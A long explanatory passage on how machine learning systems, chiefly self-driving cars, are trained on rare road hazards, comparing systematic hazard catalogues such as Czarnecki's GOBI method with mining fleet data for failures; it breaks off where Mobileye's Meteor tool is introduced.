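# Training machine learning systems on catalogued examples of rare hazards

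## How a learning system meets a rare hazard

Engineers who build machine learning systems for safety-critical work often train them on collections of dangers that seldom appear in ordinary data. The main example is the self-driving car. Its software learns from recordings of driving, nearly all of which is uneventful, so the recordings contain very few burst tyres, flooded underpasses or downed power lines. Engineers therefore look for such events elsewhere, for instance in dashcam videos posted online, and add them to the training data. Weather forecasters and doctors face the same scarcity with record storms and rare diseases.

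A hazard catalogue is an organised list of rare dangers, usually with recordings of each. *Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026) presents one from the University of Waterloo in Canada, with more than 300 kinds of road hazard and over a thousand recordings. Czarnecki accepts that it is incomplete. Hardly anyone disputes that such lists leave things out, but people disagree about how much this matters. Their disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of how a model learns from examples.

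### Learning from examples

An early and very plain case is the driving network that engineers at the chip company NVIDIA described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). They filmed the road from a car while a person drove it, and logged the person's steering at the same moments. Each training example paired one image with one number, the steering command that went with it. (The number was 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. On a straight road the radius is infinite, and 1/r is conveniently zero.)

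Training then ran in a loop. The network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, took in an image and produced a steering command. The training program calculated the error, which is the difference between this command and the desired one, and changed the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough rounds, the network could steer using images from a single front camera.

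Newer systems take in more input and usually produce a planned path for the next few seconds instead of one steering angle, but the loop is the same. This method is called imitation learning. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm, calls it the standard approach for end-to-end driving. In end-to-end driving, one model turns sensor input into driving decisions without hand-designed steps in between.

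In practice the program averages the error over many examples before each adjustment. If $\ell_i(w)$ is the error on example $i$ with weights $w$, the program computes

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w),$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $\nabla L$ is the gradient (the direction in which the average error rises fastest) and $\eta$ is a small step size. Each example contributes one $N$-th of the average. A situation that makes up 2% of the examples therefore supplies roughly 2% of the adjustment. (Only roughly, because an example with a large error pulls harder on the weights than one with a small error.) Nothing in the average reflects the fact that a missed brake costs far more than a slightly wobbly cruise.

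Driving data are lopsided even for ordinary manoeuvres. Sudhakar and colleagues found hard braking in about 1.5% of frames in their own driving logs, and pulling away from a standstill in about 2.8%. *FlowDrive* (Wang, Taş and colleagues, 2025) reports a starker imbalance in nuPlan, a large public collection of recorded driving. A sample of a million training scenarios might include about 350,000 of a car standing still and about one of a car changing lanes with another vehicle ahead of it. If lane changes can be that scarce, an exploding manhole will normally be absent from the data, and training will then make no adjustments in response to it.

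The effects can be hard to detect. Sudhakar and colleagues describe models that stop well at a traffic light but then fail to start moving again. This fault barely affects the usual score, the average distance between the predicted path and the path the human drove, because the score is averaged over the same unbalanced set of frames.

### Long tails, edge cases and corner cases

Engineers expect rare hazards to form a long tail (also called a heavy tail), which is a very large number of situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. If there were only fifty kinds of hazard, they would be a modest problem. Suppose instead that there are 100,000 kinds, and that a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles on average. A driver would not expect to meet any particular kind, but a fleet would meet a hazard of some kind about every thousand miles. A log of a million miles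 would therefore contain about a thousand hazards, nearly all of different kinds, and about 99,000 kinds would be missing from it.

People in the industry call these situations "edge cases". In *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) found no consistent definition of the term. In everyday use, it means something odd. In February 2026, the news site Tech Brew reported one chief executive's example, a person walking down the street with a disco ball. It added that trouble around school buses often does not count as an edge case, because school buses are common.

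In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, defines an edge case differently, as anything under-represented in the training data or missing from them, whether or not people find it rare. His team once tested an early vision system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. By this definition, something as ordinary as a yellow raincoat or a school bus can be an edge case. The definition is more useful here because a network's errors depend on its data, not on what surprises people.

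Koopman also argues that, absent an equipment defect, any mistake by the vehicle shows by definition that it had met something on which it was under-trained, though he notes that some people might object. This claim is harder to accept, because whether the fault lay in the data should be settled by evidence rather than by definition. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish two cases. A detector may miss a traffic sign because the sign appears in only a handful of training images. It may also miss a sign because the developers chose training settings that gave the best overall score, and under those settings the model never learned that sign. Adding images is the obvious fix in the first case but may not help in the second.

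A corner case, as the term is used here, involves several unusual values at once, such as lost cargo on the road in fog. Some writers instead reserve "edge case" for an extreme value of a single parameter and "corner case" for a rare combination of normal values. Rahmani and colleagues report that many use the two terms interchangeably. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, cites a view that a corner case is an edge case only if its combination of conditions is uncommon and novel.

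Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, drop the lists of odd situations entirely. For them a new observation $x$ with its correct label $y$ is a corner case if and only if

$$P_{D}(x,y)\approx 0,$$

where $P_D$ is the distribution of the data on which the model trained. So their "corner case" is close to Koopman's "edge case". One of their reasons is the traffic jam, which an earlier scheme classed as an anomaly, although some automated systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. It also follows from their definition that a case stops being a corner case once engineers add data of that kind. That is true as a matter of words. Whether the car then drives any better is a separate matter.

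The term "hazardous condition" refers to danger, whereas "edge case" concerns how well the data represent a situation. Czarnecki defines a hazardous condition as one in a driving scenario that creates or increases the risk of a crash or other harm, and so calls for recognition and a response. His standard example is an exploding manhole. A lorry braking sharply ahead is also hazardous, but may be reasonably well represented in the data. The disco ball is probably an edge case and probably harmless. Hazard catalogues are meant to cover conditions that are both hazardous and poorly represented in the data.

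### From a kind of hazard to a single recording

"Exploding manhole" names a kind of event. A network cannot train on a kind of event, and it helps to see exactly why.

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three levels of scenario description. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as "a car in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway follows a truck around a bend". A logical scenario replaces the words with measurable quantities and gives each a range. In this example, the quantities are the lane width, the radius of the curve and the positions of the two vehicles along the lane. A logical scenario can also include conditions, so "follows" becomes the requirement that the truck's position be greater than the car's. A concrete scenario gives each quantity a single value, such as a lane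 width of 3.5 metres, a radius of 600 metres, and positions of 40 metres for the car and 95 metres for the truck.

One logical scenario can yield any number of concrete scenarios. Ten values for each of four quantities give 10,000 combinations, and ten values for each of ten quantities give ten billion. Menzel and colleagues point out that a real description needs many more than four quantities, such as the truck's dimensions, weight and engine power.

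A training example is always a concrete scenario, or a moment from one. The training loop compares one output with one desired output for each input, and a camera image cannot show a range of curve radii. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a concrete scenario as a mapping that assigns a complete scene to every moment in a stretch of time, which is essentially what a log of sensor measurements provides.

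A recording of a hazard also fixes the conditions around it, such as the place, light and weather. One of Czarnecki's annotated recordings, catalogued as "tire blowout", is a dashcam video from a motorway in Burlington, Ontario, on 26 May 2020. The blowout occurs between 11.01 and 13.67 seconds into the video, in daylight, with few clouds and dry asphalt, so the video doesn't show what a blowout looks like at night in the rain.

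*Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how engineers also work in the opposite direction, finding concrete scenarios in test-drive data and assigning each to a logical scenario, or creating a new one where none fits. The people sorting the scenarios can already see that the tyre in the Burlington video matters and the clouds don't. But a network trained on the recording and the desired response has to learn which features matter from the examples, and with only one example, or five, it may learn the wrong ones.

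### Gaps in the data

A driving model has to handle images that differ from its training examples, since no two camera images are quite alike. A model is assumed to handle new situations properly when they resemble the training data closely enough. Data that do not resemble them are called "out-of-distribution". The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines test data as out-of-distribution when the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs differs from the one behind the training data, $P^{\text{train}}(X,Y)\neq P^{\text{test}}(X,Y)$. A common case is a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night. The images have changed, although the relation between images and correct labels is the same, since a pedestrian at night is still a pedestrian.

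For non-specialists, Koopman pictures the training data as dots on a sheet of paper, with one cluster from dry days and another from wet days. A road that is still damp after the rain has stopped falls between the clusters. The model may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet, when the right response is somewhere in between. A flooded or frozen road lies far from both clusters, where the model has nothing to extrapolate from.

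Damp roads and floods are easy to think of, and an engineer who notices that the data contain no damp roads can send cars out after a shower. Koopman considers it trickier when an event belongs to the distribution the engineers meant to record but is so rare that the sample missed it. For example, spilled oil or sand occasionally makes pavement slippery on a dry day. The dry-day recordings were supposed to represent these spills too, but happen to contain none.

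His illustration is a lottery. Suppose someone tries to learn the payoffs of the American Powerball lottery by recording the outcomes of a million tickets. The chance that any one ticket wins the grand prize is 1 in 292,201,338, so the chance that the record includes even one such win is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{292{,}201{,}338}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.3\%.$$

A dataset would need about 200 million Powerball tickets to have an even chance of including a jackpot winner. A model trained on a million tickets would almost certainly have no example of a win. Severe crashes are also rare. By Koopman's rough estimate, the chance of death in a mile of driving is about one in 97 million, roughly the same as the chance of winning the jackpot with three Powerball tickets.

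The oil patch is out-of-distribution under the definition that Schmidt and colleagues use, which is based on the data actually collected. It is not under the survey's definition, because the world has not changed between training and use; the sample was just incomplete. The distinction matters in practice because more driving on the same roads in the same weather will eventually record an oil patch, though only as often as oil patches occur, but will never record a flood.

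The coverage of a dataset or catalogue is the share of relevant situations that it represents, by some stated measure. "Relevant" usually means relevant to the operational design domain, the places and conditions in which the system is designed to work. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe. Czarnecki wants a catalogue to account for every reasonably foreseeable road hazard within that domain. Whether coverage is good or poor can depend entirely on the measure. The million lottery tickets have excellent coverage by frequency, since the next ticket will almost certainly have an outcome already on record, but poor coverage by the size of the prizes.

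### Where the views part

The danger outside the catalogue depends on the unseen mass, which is the probability that the next hazard is of a kind not yet recorded, and on the harm those unrecorded hazards would do. Koopman holds that the supply of edge cases is for practical purposes infinite, but an endless supply of unrecorded hazards could carry a great deal of risk or rather little.

Koopman warns that retraining a system to fix a known edge case may not work, although the design of the loop implies that it should help. A car could pass the recorded case and still fail similar ones, as the Burlington video suggests.

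Companies already train on simulated storms and broken traffic equipment, according to Tech Brew. In principle, generated examples can stand in for recorded ones, because Neurohr and colleagues count both logged simulation data and road measurements as concrete scenarios. But it has not yet been shown that a network learns the same things from a simulated flood as from a real one.

Koopman thinks the aim has always been to catch enough edge cases that people will accept the risk from the rest, rather than to catch them all. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels edge-case data for its clients, told Tech Brew that carmakers have learned the bar is closer to 99.997% than to 99.9%. Without a stated measure, such as per mile, per trip or per hazard met, it is difficult to know what a carmaker would have to show to meet that bar.

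## The case for listing hazards systematically

The case for a systematic catalogue is that people could name many road hazards before a car meets them if they went through the possibilities in order. If a developer instead adds entries only after accidents, somebody has to have each accident first. Czarnecki mentions driverless taxis that drove over downed power lines and over a pressurised fire hose. A firefighter asked in advance what a car should never drive over would probably have named both.

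Under the industry standard ISO 21448, developers should look for dangerous situations they don't yet know about, but Czarnecki notes that the standard includes no systematic method for finding them. His own method is GOBI, short for guideword- and ontology-based method of hazard identification. It has five steps, and analysts use what they learn in the later steps to revise the earlier ones.

### From parts of the road to kinds of danger

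The first step is to build an ontology, which here means an organised vocabulary of everything a car might meet. It records which things are kinds of other things (a tanker is a kind of lorry) and which are parts of other things (a cover is part of a manhole). The ontology covers roads, vehicles, pedestrians and animals, as well as weather, buildings, utility lines, festivals, protests, and trains and aircraft that might end up in the way. It leaves out faults inside the car.

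In the second step, analysts combine the elements of this vocabulary with guidewords, which suggest how something could depart from normal. Pairing "malfunctioning" with "traffic lights" gives one hazardous condition, and pairing "exploding" with "manhole" gives another. Czarnecki's list has 98 guidewords, from "abandoned" to "vision restricted". Combined with 500 elements, they would make 49,000 pairs. Most would be implausible, such as "fatigued" with "manhole", so experts discard those, sometimes with the help of a language model.

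Some guidewords help the analyst more than others. An analyst given "exploding" knows what to picture, but "unusual", "rare" and "surprising", which are also on the list, hardly narrow anything down. An analyst who applies "unusual" to "pedestrian" still has to think of the pogo stick, which has its own entry in the catalogue.

Safety engineers used guidewords long before self-driving cars existed, in a method called HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis). HAZOP analysts apply words such as "more", "less" and "late" to quantities in a system's design, such as the flow through a pipe. GOBI applies a larger and more varied set of words to the system's surroundings.

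There is some evidence that lists made this way identify real difficulties. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues adapted HAZOP to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They paired 52 parameters, such as the texture of an object or the intensity of a light source, with 17 guidewords. Working through the 884 combinations took a year and produced 947 entries, since one combination can have several meanings. Experts then judged 289 entries relevant to stereo vision, in which a computer estimates distance by comparing images from two cameras, and looked for these hazards in three standard test sets. KITTI, a collection of street scenes, contained the most, with only 76 of the 289.

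The team also marked where listed hazards appeared in the images and ran six stereo algorithms on them. For every algorithm and every test set, the error rate was higher in the marked areas than in the images as a whole, by a factor of 1.05 to 2.23. (The KITTI figures are less reliable because that dataset gives the correct distance for fewer than half of the pixels.) So the experts' list did identify places where the algorithms made more errors. But the hazards were things like glare and blank surfaces, which specialists in stereo vision would expect to cause trouble, so the result is weaker evidence about events as odd as an exploding manhole.

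### What to do about a smoking manhole

The third step is hazard analysis. For each condition, analysts work out the causes, the warning signs, the likelihood, the possible harm and the right response.

In Czarnecki's analysis of exploding manholes, flammable gas from smouldering cable insulation, sewers or a leaking gas pipe collects in the shaft, and a spark ignites it. Road salt adds to the risk by corroding the wiring. The explosion can overturn a car passing above or drive the cover through its floor. The cover may also fly tens of metres into the air and land on other traffic, leaving an open hole, while nearby drivers brake or swerve.

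Before a manhole explodes, smoke sometimes escapes through the vents in its cover, possibly for minutes. Czarnecki wants an automated car to detect the smoke, anticipate an explosion and keep its distance. If the manhole does explode, the car should track the cover and other debris, take another route and alert a traffic management centre. A developer who collected only videos of explosions could easily miss the smoke, which is the most useful part, because many of those videos might begin too late to show it.

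The analysis also shows that manhole explosions are more common than they seem. New York City's fire department had nearly 4,000 dispatches for them between 2009 and 2018, or about one a day. A large fleet of driverless taxis there would probably encounter one.

Writing down the response matters because a car can recognise a hazard and still handle it badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, the car detected the water, slowed down and carried on. Czarnecki's catalogue includes floods, but a developer who ticked off that entry because the car could detect floodwater would have missed the fault. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted where and when its cars drove to make them less likely to meet a flooded fast road.

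System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), an established technique, deals with this sort of fault. Its users examine the commands a control system can give and ask when each would be unsafe. Czarnecki suggests first using GOBI to identify what the car may encounter, then using STPA to study how it might respond wrongly.

### Three and a half seconds in Burlington

The fourth step is to search for public recordings of each condition, from dashcams, doorbell cameras, drones or phones. Text searches often need several attempts. Once analysts have one good image, they can search for others that look similar, and if they have none, they can generate one with AI and search with that. They then have to check that the recordings they find are authentic, for instance by comparing them with news reports.

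In the fifth step, analysts annotate the recording. They note where, when and how somebody filmed it, and describe the general conditions, such as the light and the road surface. They also list every hazardous condition that appears, with its start and end times, and add details of related objects and events. For the burst tyre in Burlington, Ontario, the annotation lists eleven conditions:

| Hazardous condition | Starts (seconds) | Ends (seconds) |
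|---|---|---|
| Tire blowout | 11.01 | 13.67 |
| Damaged vehicle in traffic | 11.01 | 14.58 |
| Dust obscuration | 11.01 | 14.58 |
| Foreign object hazard | 11.11 | 14.41 |
| Vehicle losing control | 11.21 | 14.58 |
| Uncontrolled moving vehicle | 11.21 | 14.58 |
| Vehicle veering into oncoming traffic | 11.21 | 14.58 |
| Vehicle part separation | 11.44 | 13.67 |
| Emergency evasive maneuver | 12.01 | 14.58 |
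| Vehicle collision with fixed object | 13.41 | 14.36 |
| Vehicle crossing median or centerline unintentionally | 13.41 | 14.58 |

In one video, a truck starts to lose control a fifth of a second after its tyre bursts, and hits a fixed object 2.2 seconds after that. The single label "tire blowout" would leave out this sequence. If the times are recorded, a developer can check whether a model detects the burst tyre before the truck swerves or only afterwards. The video can also serve as an example of dust or flying debris.

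Imitation learning also needs the path that the car with the camera should have taken, and Czarnecki describes no field for that. The general advice in the hazard analysis, such as "avoid the affected area" for a manhole, does not specify a path. As they stand, the recordings are better suited to teaching a model to recognise hazards than to steer around them.

A single camera also captures only part of the scene. Czarnecki acknowledges that a view in all directions might reveal contributing causes or change the interpretation of an event. Analysts also can't leave the annotation to software. Vision-language models, which can describe a scene in words, can propose labels, but he finds they often misidentify objects and miss important cues, especially in fast or cluttered scenes. When a new video leads to a new category, people may have to revise finished annotations.

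### What looking added to deduction

Czarnecki reports 347 hazardous conditions, illustrated by 893 videos and 344 images. If each recording showed only one condition, there would be between three and four recordings per condition. The average is higher because the Burlington video alone illustrates eleven.

About 100 of the conditions now on the list came from the first deductive pass, in which GPT-4 and GPT-5 helped to generate candidates. The other 250 or so emerged from finding and analysing recordings. Reasoning from guidewords is evidently not enough by itself to identify most of the conditions, even with the help of language models trained on much of the internet.

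The ratio needs careful interpretation. Czarnecki kept adding guidewords during the work, and a second pass with all 98 would presumably find more than the first did. Some of the later conditions may also be finer divisions of earlier ones. For example, merging the eleven manhole entries into one would not change what the catalogue covers. Deduction also contributed to entries after the first hundred, because an analyst needs the name of a hazard before searching for videos of it, and many of the later discoveries turned up in searches for something else.

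Public videos are biased toward striking events, because those are what people share. Czarnecki considers this an advantage. By one estimate, about 30% of vehicles in the United States have a dashcam, so human drivers film far more rare events than any single company's fleet could, and they tend to upload the unusual ones. He is surely right about exploding manholes, but the bias is less helpful with dull hazards, since hardly anyone would upload a video of Koopman's pedestrian in a yellow raincoat. Guidewords can fill some of these gaps, because an analyst can apply "poorly visible" to "pedestrian" even if nobody has posted an example, though no guideword on the list leads naturally to yellow clothing.

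The number of videos of a hazard also doesn't show how often it happens, so developers can't use it to decide which hazards to tackle first. Czarnecki's example is skitching, in which someone on a skateboard or bicycle holds on to a moving vehicle. Videos of it are easy to find, but videos of an earthquake filmed from a car on a bridge are hard to find. Czarnecki suggests having experts sort hazards into coarse classes of likelihood instead. He admits that severity is hard to judge too, because it depends on the details of the scenario.

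A hazard's likelihood also varies from place to place. People riding on the roof of a van are an edge case in North America but may be fairly common in parts of South-East Asia and Africa. Most of Czarnecki's recordings come from the United States and Canada, and his catalogue reflects this. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026), a collection of road scenes from Bangladesh, sorts hazards into eleven kinds. Some of them, such as waterlogged roads, are also in Czarnecki's catalogue, but it has no entry for rickshaws or roadside markets. A developer using the catalogue in Dhaka would have to repeat much of the search for hazards there.

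### Learning from crash reports

Crash reports are the obvious alternative to dashcam videos, and language models have made it practical to read them in bulk. *CRASH* (Silva, Yasmin and Shoker, 2026) started with 7,892 incident reports from the US regulator's database and kept 2,168 after removing those with missing or redacted descriptions. It kept 1,764 of the 1,790 reports on automated driving systems. Nearly all the removed reports concerned driver-assistance systems or fell into a residual category.

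Five researchers reviewed a sample of 50 of the remaining reports and judged that up to 68% did not contain enough information to identify which part of the driving system had failed. Silva and colleagues also found that about half of all the incidents involved rear-end collisions, so a developer has to read many reports of common crashes to find a rare hazard.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety Performance in Mixed Traffic* describes one way to list hazards systematically. Its language models flag high-risk phrases and statistically unusual accounts in crash reports. They also extract facts from each report so that a clustering program can isolate crashes unlike the rest. These edge cases involved strange behaviour by the other party, people outside vehicles, something unusual about the road, or a disengaged automated system more often than other crashes did.

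A catalogue of dashcam videos will mostly miss disengagement. Czarnecki drew most of his scenarios from human driving, and he accepts that automation has hazards of its own. Crash reports are therefore a good supplement to the videos, but a poor substitute for them, because a report normally exists only if there was a crash. A driver who sees smoke coming from a manhole and turns off in time files no report, but may well post the video.

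### Broad and narrow categories

Czarnecki calls the list inherently open-ended but argues that broad categories can cover instances that nobody listed. A catalogue entry for foreign objects, for example, covers a sofa on the motorway even if nobody thought of that case.

A very broad category, however, gives little guidance. Newspaper, fire hoses and live cables are all foreign objects, but a car can usually drive over a sheet of newspaper, while it should stop short of a fire hose and keep well away from a live cable. The catalogue has separate entries for hoses and power lines under the general one. Czarnecki describes a recurring tension between adding specialised categories like these and keeping general ones with attributes, and he thinks the choice matters less than the catalogue's coverage.

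A shortage of recordings can force researchers to group hazards together. For *WildDash*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues turned the earlier computer-vision checklist into a test set of dashcam images. They wanted to measure the effect of each hazard separately, but they could not find enough real images for each. They also could not always tell which hazard was responsible, since an image may be blurred by motion or by poor focus. They therefore merged the hazards into ten clusters. The "particles" cluster includes fog, rain and snow, so a developer whose model does badly on it still has to find out which of them is the problem.

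Categories can also be based on remedies. *OD-RASE* (2026) describes training data for a model that proposes safer road layouts. Experts sorted more than 390 cases into 30 types of accident-prone road structure, then reduced these to 11, with 10 corresponding kinds of improvement, or nearly one category per remedy. A similar rule might suit hazard catalogues, where two hazards would share an entry if the car should respond to both in the same way.

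Two of Waymo's recalls show that the reply about broad categories leaves much unanswered. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* covered the first, which followed incidents in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes. (The other recall that day concerned police hand signals.) Czarnecki's catalogue, published in May, had an entry for roadblocks, but Waymo would have known without it that roads sometimes close.

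A broad entry for closed roads covers both closed ramps and closed lanes, but a network trained on some closures may not handle one with a different arrangement of signs and cones. Czarnecki proposes building systems that can handle representative cases from each broad category. This protects against unlisted hazards only if a system that handles the representative cases also handles the rest of the category.

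## The case for finding failures in fleet data and training on them

A developer with many cars on the road can instead start with the situations the cars have met and the mistakes they made. For example, a list of the pedestrians missed by the vision system that Koopman's team tested would have included unusually many people wearing yellow, and nobody would have needed to think of the colour beforehand.

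The argument is strongest for very large fleets. The trade site Teslarati reports that Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy put the fleet's output at the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day. If that means 500 years at the wheel at an average of 30 mph, it comes to about 130 million miles a day. In the earlier illustration, with 100,000 kinds of hazard that each turn up once in 100 million miles, a fleet of this size would encounter all but about ten kinds within a week. Real hazards do not share a single rate, and some are surely much rarer than this. Noticing the hazards would then be harder than encountering them, since nobody can watch 500 years of video a day.

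### Filtering six million miles

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers at Waymo did this filtering for a public collection of difficult driving scenes. Waymo's software had already labelled the driving logs with the objects it detected, their tracks and their likely movements. The engineers wrote rules that run on these labels and grouped the rules into clusters such as construction, cyclists and foreign objects. One rule looks for an oncoming vehicle that cuts across the car's path, and others look for a cyclist losing control or a flooded road. For a cluster called "spotlight", the engineers had Gemini, Google's multimodal language model, search the logs for particular unusual objects.

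One case study started with 6,391,012 miles of recent driving logs. Filtering rules kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers accepted about 30% of that, leaving about 2,070 miles, or 0.03% of the total. Some later papers quote 0.003%, which is ten times too low. The released collection has 4,021 segments of about 20 seconds each.

Segments like these are better training material than dashcam videos because eight cameras cover the car's whole surroundings and the log includes the path the car took over the next five seconds. Imitation learning needs such a path as its desired output, and Czarnecki's annotations don't include one. The path taken may not be the best one, so for part of the collection Waymo's raters also scored three possible paths from 0 to 10, starting at the moment when the car had to make a decision. They took off two points for a problem with safety, legality or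 reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency.

The 0.03% that Xu and colleagues give as the frequency of long-tail events in daily driving counts only events that the rules caught and the reviewers accepted. The reviewers found that about 70% of the catches were false, but they saw only what the rules had kept. The case study does not estimate how many hazards the rules missed in the other 6.38 million miles. The people who wrote the rules had also already thought of cyclists losing control, so to that extent Waymo's mining starts from a hazard catalogue too, although a short one.

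### What counts as rare

Other collections rely less on hand-written rules, but their makers still needed a definition of rarity, and the definitions pick out quite different scenes.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, worked with logs from Motional, a developer of driverless taxis. They cut the logs into more than 100,000 clips of 30 seconds and had Gemini score each from 1 to 10, using only the front camera. Clips that scored 5 or more went to human experts, who confirmed 81.72% of them. The final collection has 20,000 clips. (The experts' acceptance rate is much higher than at Waymo, but Motional's engineers had already filtered the logs once, so the two rates are not comparable.)

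Under the instructions to Gemini, a clip of an unusual object is valuable only if the object makes the vehicle change its behaviour, for example by braking, yielding or changing lanes. A sofa in the lane that forces a swerve is therefore worth much more than one on the verge. This rule is sensible for imitation learning, because a clip in which the driver carries on as normal mostly teaches normal driving. It works badly when the vehicle is at fault. A driverless taxi that rolls over a downed power line without slowing has not changed its behaviour, so the clip should get a low score and never reach an expert.

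Most of the clips are also fairly mild. About 81% score 5 or 6, meaning they show events that require a clear reaction but involve no near-conflict. Only 0.4%, or about 80 clips, score 9 or 10, the range for imminent collisions and highly unusual hazards. Work zones make up a large share of the rest.

In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) define rarity by comparison with an older dataset, nuScenes. Their own dataset, KITScenes LongTail, has 1,000 nine-second scenarios recorded in Germany over two years. They rank the categories in nuScenes by frequency, add them up until the total reaches 80% of the data, and count the rest as long-tail. About 88% of nuScenes is daytime driving, so daytime alone passes the cut-off and all night driving counts as long-tail. Overtaking at more than 100 km/h also counts, since the top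 speed in nuScenes is about 60 km/h.

Night driving is common, and it fits Koopman's definition of an edge case only for a system whose training data resemble nuScenes. A company that has recorded plenty of night driving would gain little from the collection's night scenes. Wagner and colleagues selected the scenes of road closures and accidents specifically instead of relying on the cut-off, so someone again had to decide what to look for.

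A more fine-grained method appears in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026). It breaks each scene into elements and gives each element $e$ a rarity

$$r(e)=\log\frac{N+\alpha}{n_e+\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of scenes, $n_e$ is the number that contain the element and $\alpha$ is a smoothing constant. If $\alpha$ is small, an element found in 10 of 100,000 scenes scores about 9.2, while one found in half of them scores 0.7. The score of a scene is the sum over its elements, with a correction so that a long list of common objects does not win. The scores helped to pick out 1,000 uncommon scenes for a test set.

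A sum of this kind is better at finding rare things than rare arrangements of common ones. Skateboarders and vans are both fairly common in cities, so a scene of skitching, in which a skateboarder holds on to a moving van, would score little higher than a scene with the two apart, unless the vocabulary had an element for skitching.

### Searching for objects by name

The makers of these collections could not say how much their filters had missed. Finding out requires people to look at everything. For *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), annotators went through 423,798 images from eleven public driving collections and marked every instance of 90 rare classes. The work took eight months, at more than a minute per image, or over 7,000 hours in total.

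The rarest objects turned out to be very scarce. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 images that Embacher and colleagues released for training and validation. Some appear in fewer than 50, or less than one image in 6,900. (Not all the classes are dangerous. One is statues of lions.)

Complete labels made it possible to measure how well a search finds these objects. Several vision-language models ranked the images using a description of each class. For a class with 40 relevant images, a perfect search would put those 40 first. Averaged over all classes, the best model's top results contained only about 18% of the images they should have. Its mean average precision, which scores the whole ranking, was 14.27% out of a possible 100%. Searching with five example pictures instead of words was worse, at 8.31% for the best model. Wrong results included ambulances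 in a search for medical staff and dirty windscreens in a search for fog.

These models had no special training on the task, and when Embacher and colleagues fine-tuned one of them, its score rose from 9.14% to 12.06%. Even so, a developer who can name a hazard will evidently still have trouble finding it in the logs. A poor search is good enough for collecting a few hundred training images, because people can throw out the wrong results and the fleet keeps recording more data. But developers cannot rely on such a search to conclude that a hazard is absent from the logs.

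### Triggers on the car

The searches described so far take place after the logs reach a data centre. Millions of customers' cars cannot upload everything they film, so some of the selection has to happen on board. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025) describes Tesla's method for doing this. It is a European patent, granted in May 2025 on an application from 2019.

Suppose the car's network has trouble with tunnel exits. Engineers first collect a limited number of examples (the patent mentions one hundred or one thousand), along with images that show no tunnel exit. They run these through the network that the cars already use and record the output of one of its later layers, typically the second to last. Call this output $h(x)$ for an image $x$. They then train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart from $h(x)$ alone. In the simplest case it calculates

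$$\text{score}(x)=a\cdot h(x)+b,$$

where training sets the weights $a$ and the constant $b$. Tesla sends this classifier, called a trigger, to the cars over the air. Whenever the score passes a threshold, the car keeps the sensor data and uploads them. People then review and label the uploads, and engineers retrain the main network and send it out in turn.

The trigger needs little computing power because the car already calculates $h(x)$ to drive. It also doesn't change the driving software, so engineers can send out new triggers often. In Karpathy's example, cars could begin gathering images of cobblestones within minutes. To keep the volume down, a trigger can include extra conditions, such as a limit of one capture every 30 minutes or a requirement that the driver has recently disengaged an automated feature.

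Accounts of two talks give some of the history behind the patent. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, an account of one of Karpathy's talks, describes a detector for stop signs partly hidden by foliage, which collected tens of thousands of new examples. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed's summary of another talk, from 2021, Tesla had by then repeated its loop of silent deployment, collection and retraining seven times and had a million 10-second videos. The company apparently had 221 triggers, since the newsletter suggests a 222nd, for inactive traffic lights on the back of a moving truck.

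The 221 triggers are in effect a hazard catalogue, not much shorter than Czarnecki's list of 347 conditions. Its great advantage is that the fleet supplies the recordings. But for each trigger, someone must still know what to look for and have about a hundred examples to start from. A trigger can also detect only what the chosen layer represents. If that layer's output is the same for a smoking manhole and an ordinary one, no choice of $a$ and $b$ will separate them.

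When a safety driver takes the wheel, the driving system has probably failed, so takeovers can help find failures without anyone first naming their type. *CoReVLA* (2025) describes a system that collects takeovers in a driving simulator, where a person in a virtual-reality headset supervises the model and steps in when it goes wrong. This method finds only failures that a person notices in time, and a driverless taxi has no driver to notice them.

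### From one failure to a class of failures

A takeover or a missed pedestrian is a single event. To train on it usefully, a developer has to work out what kind of event it was and find more of the same kind. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems to carmakers, has automated this step with a tool called Meteor. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, explain how it works. (Shashua is a co-founder of the company.)

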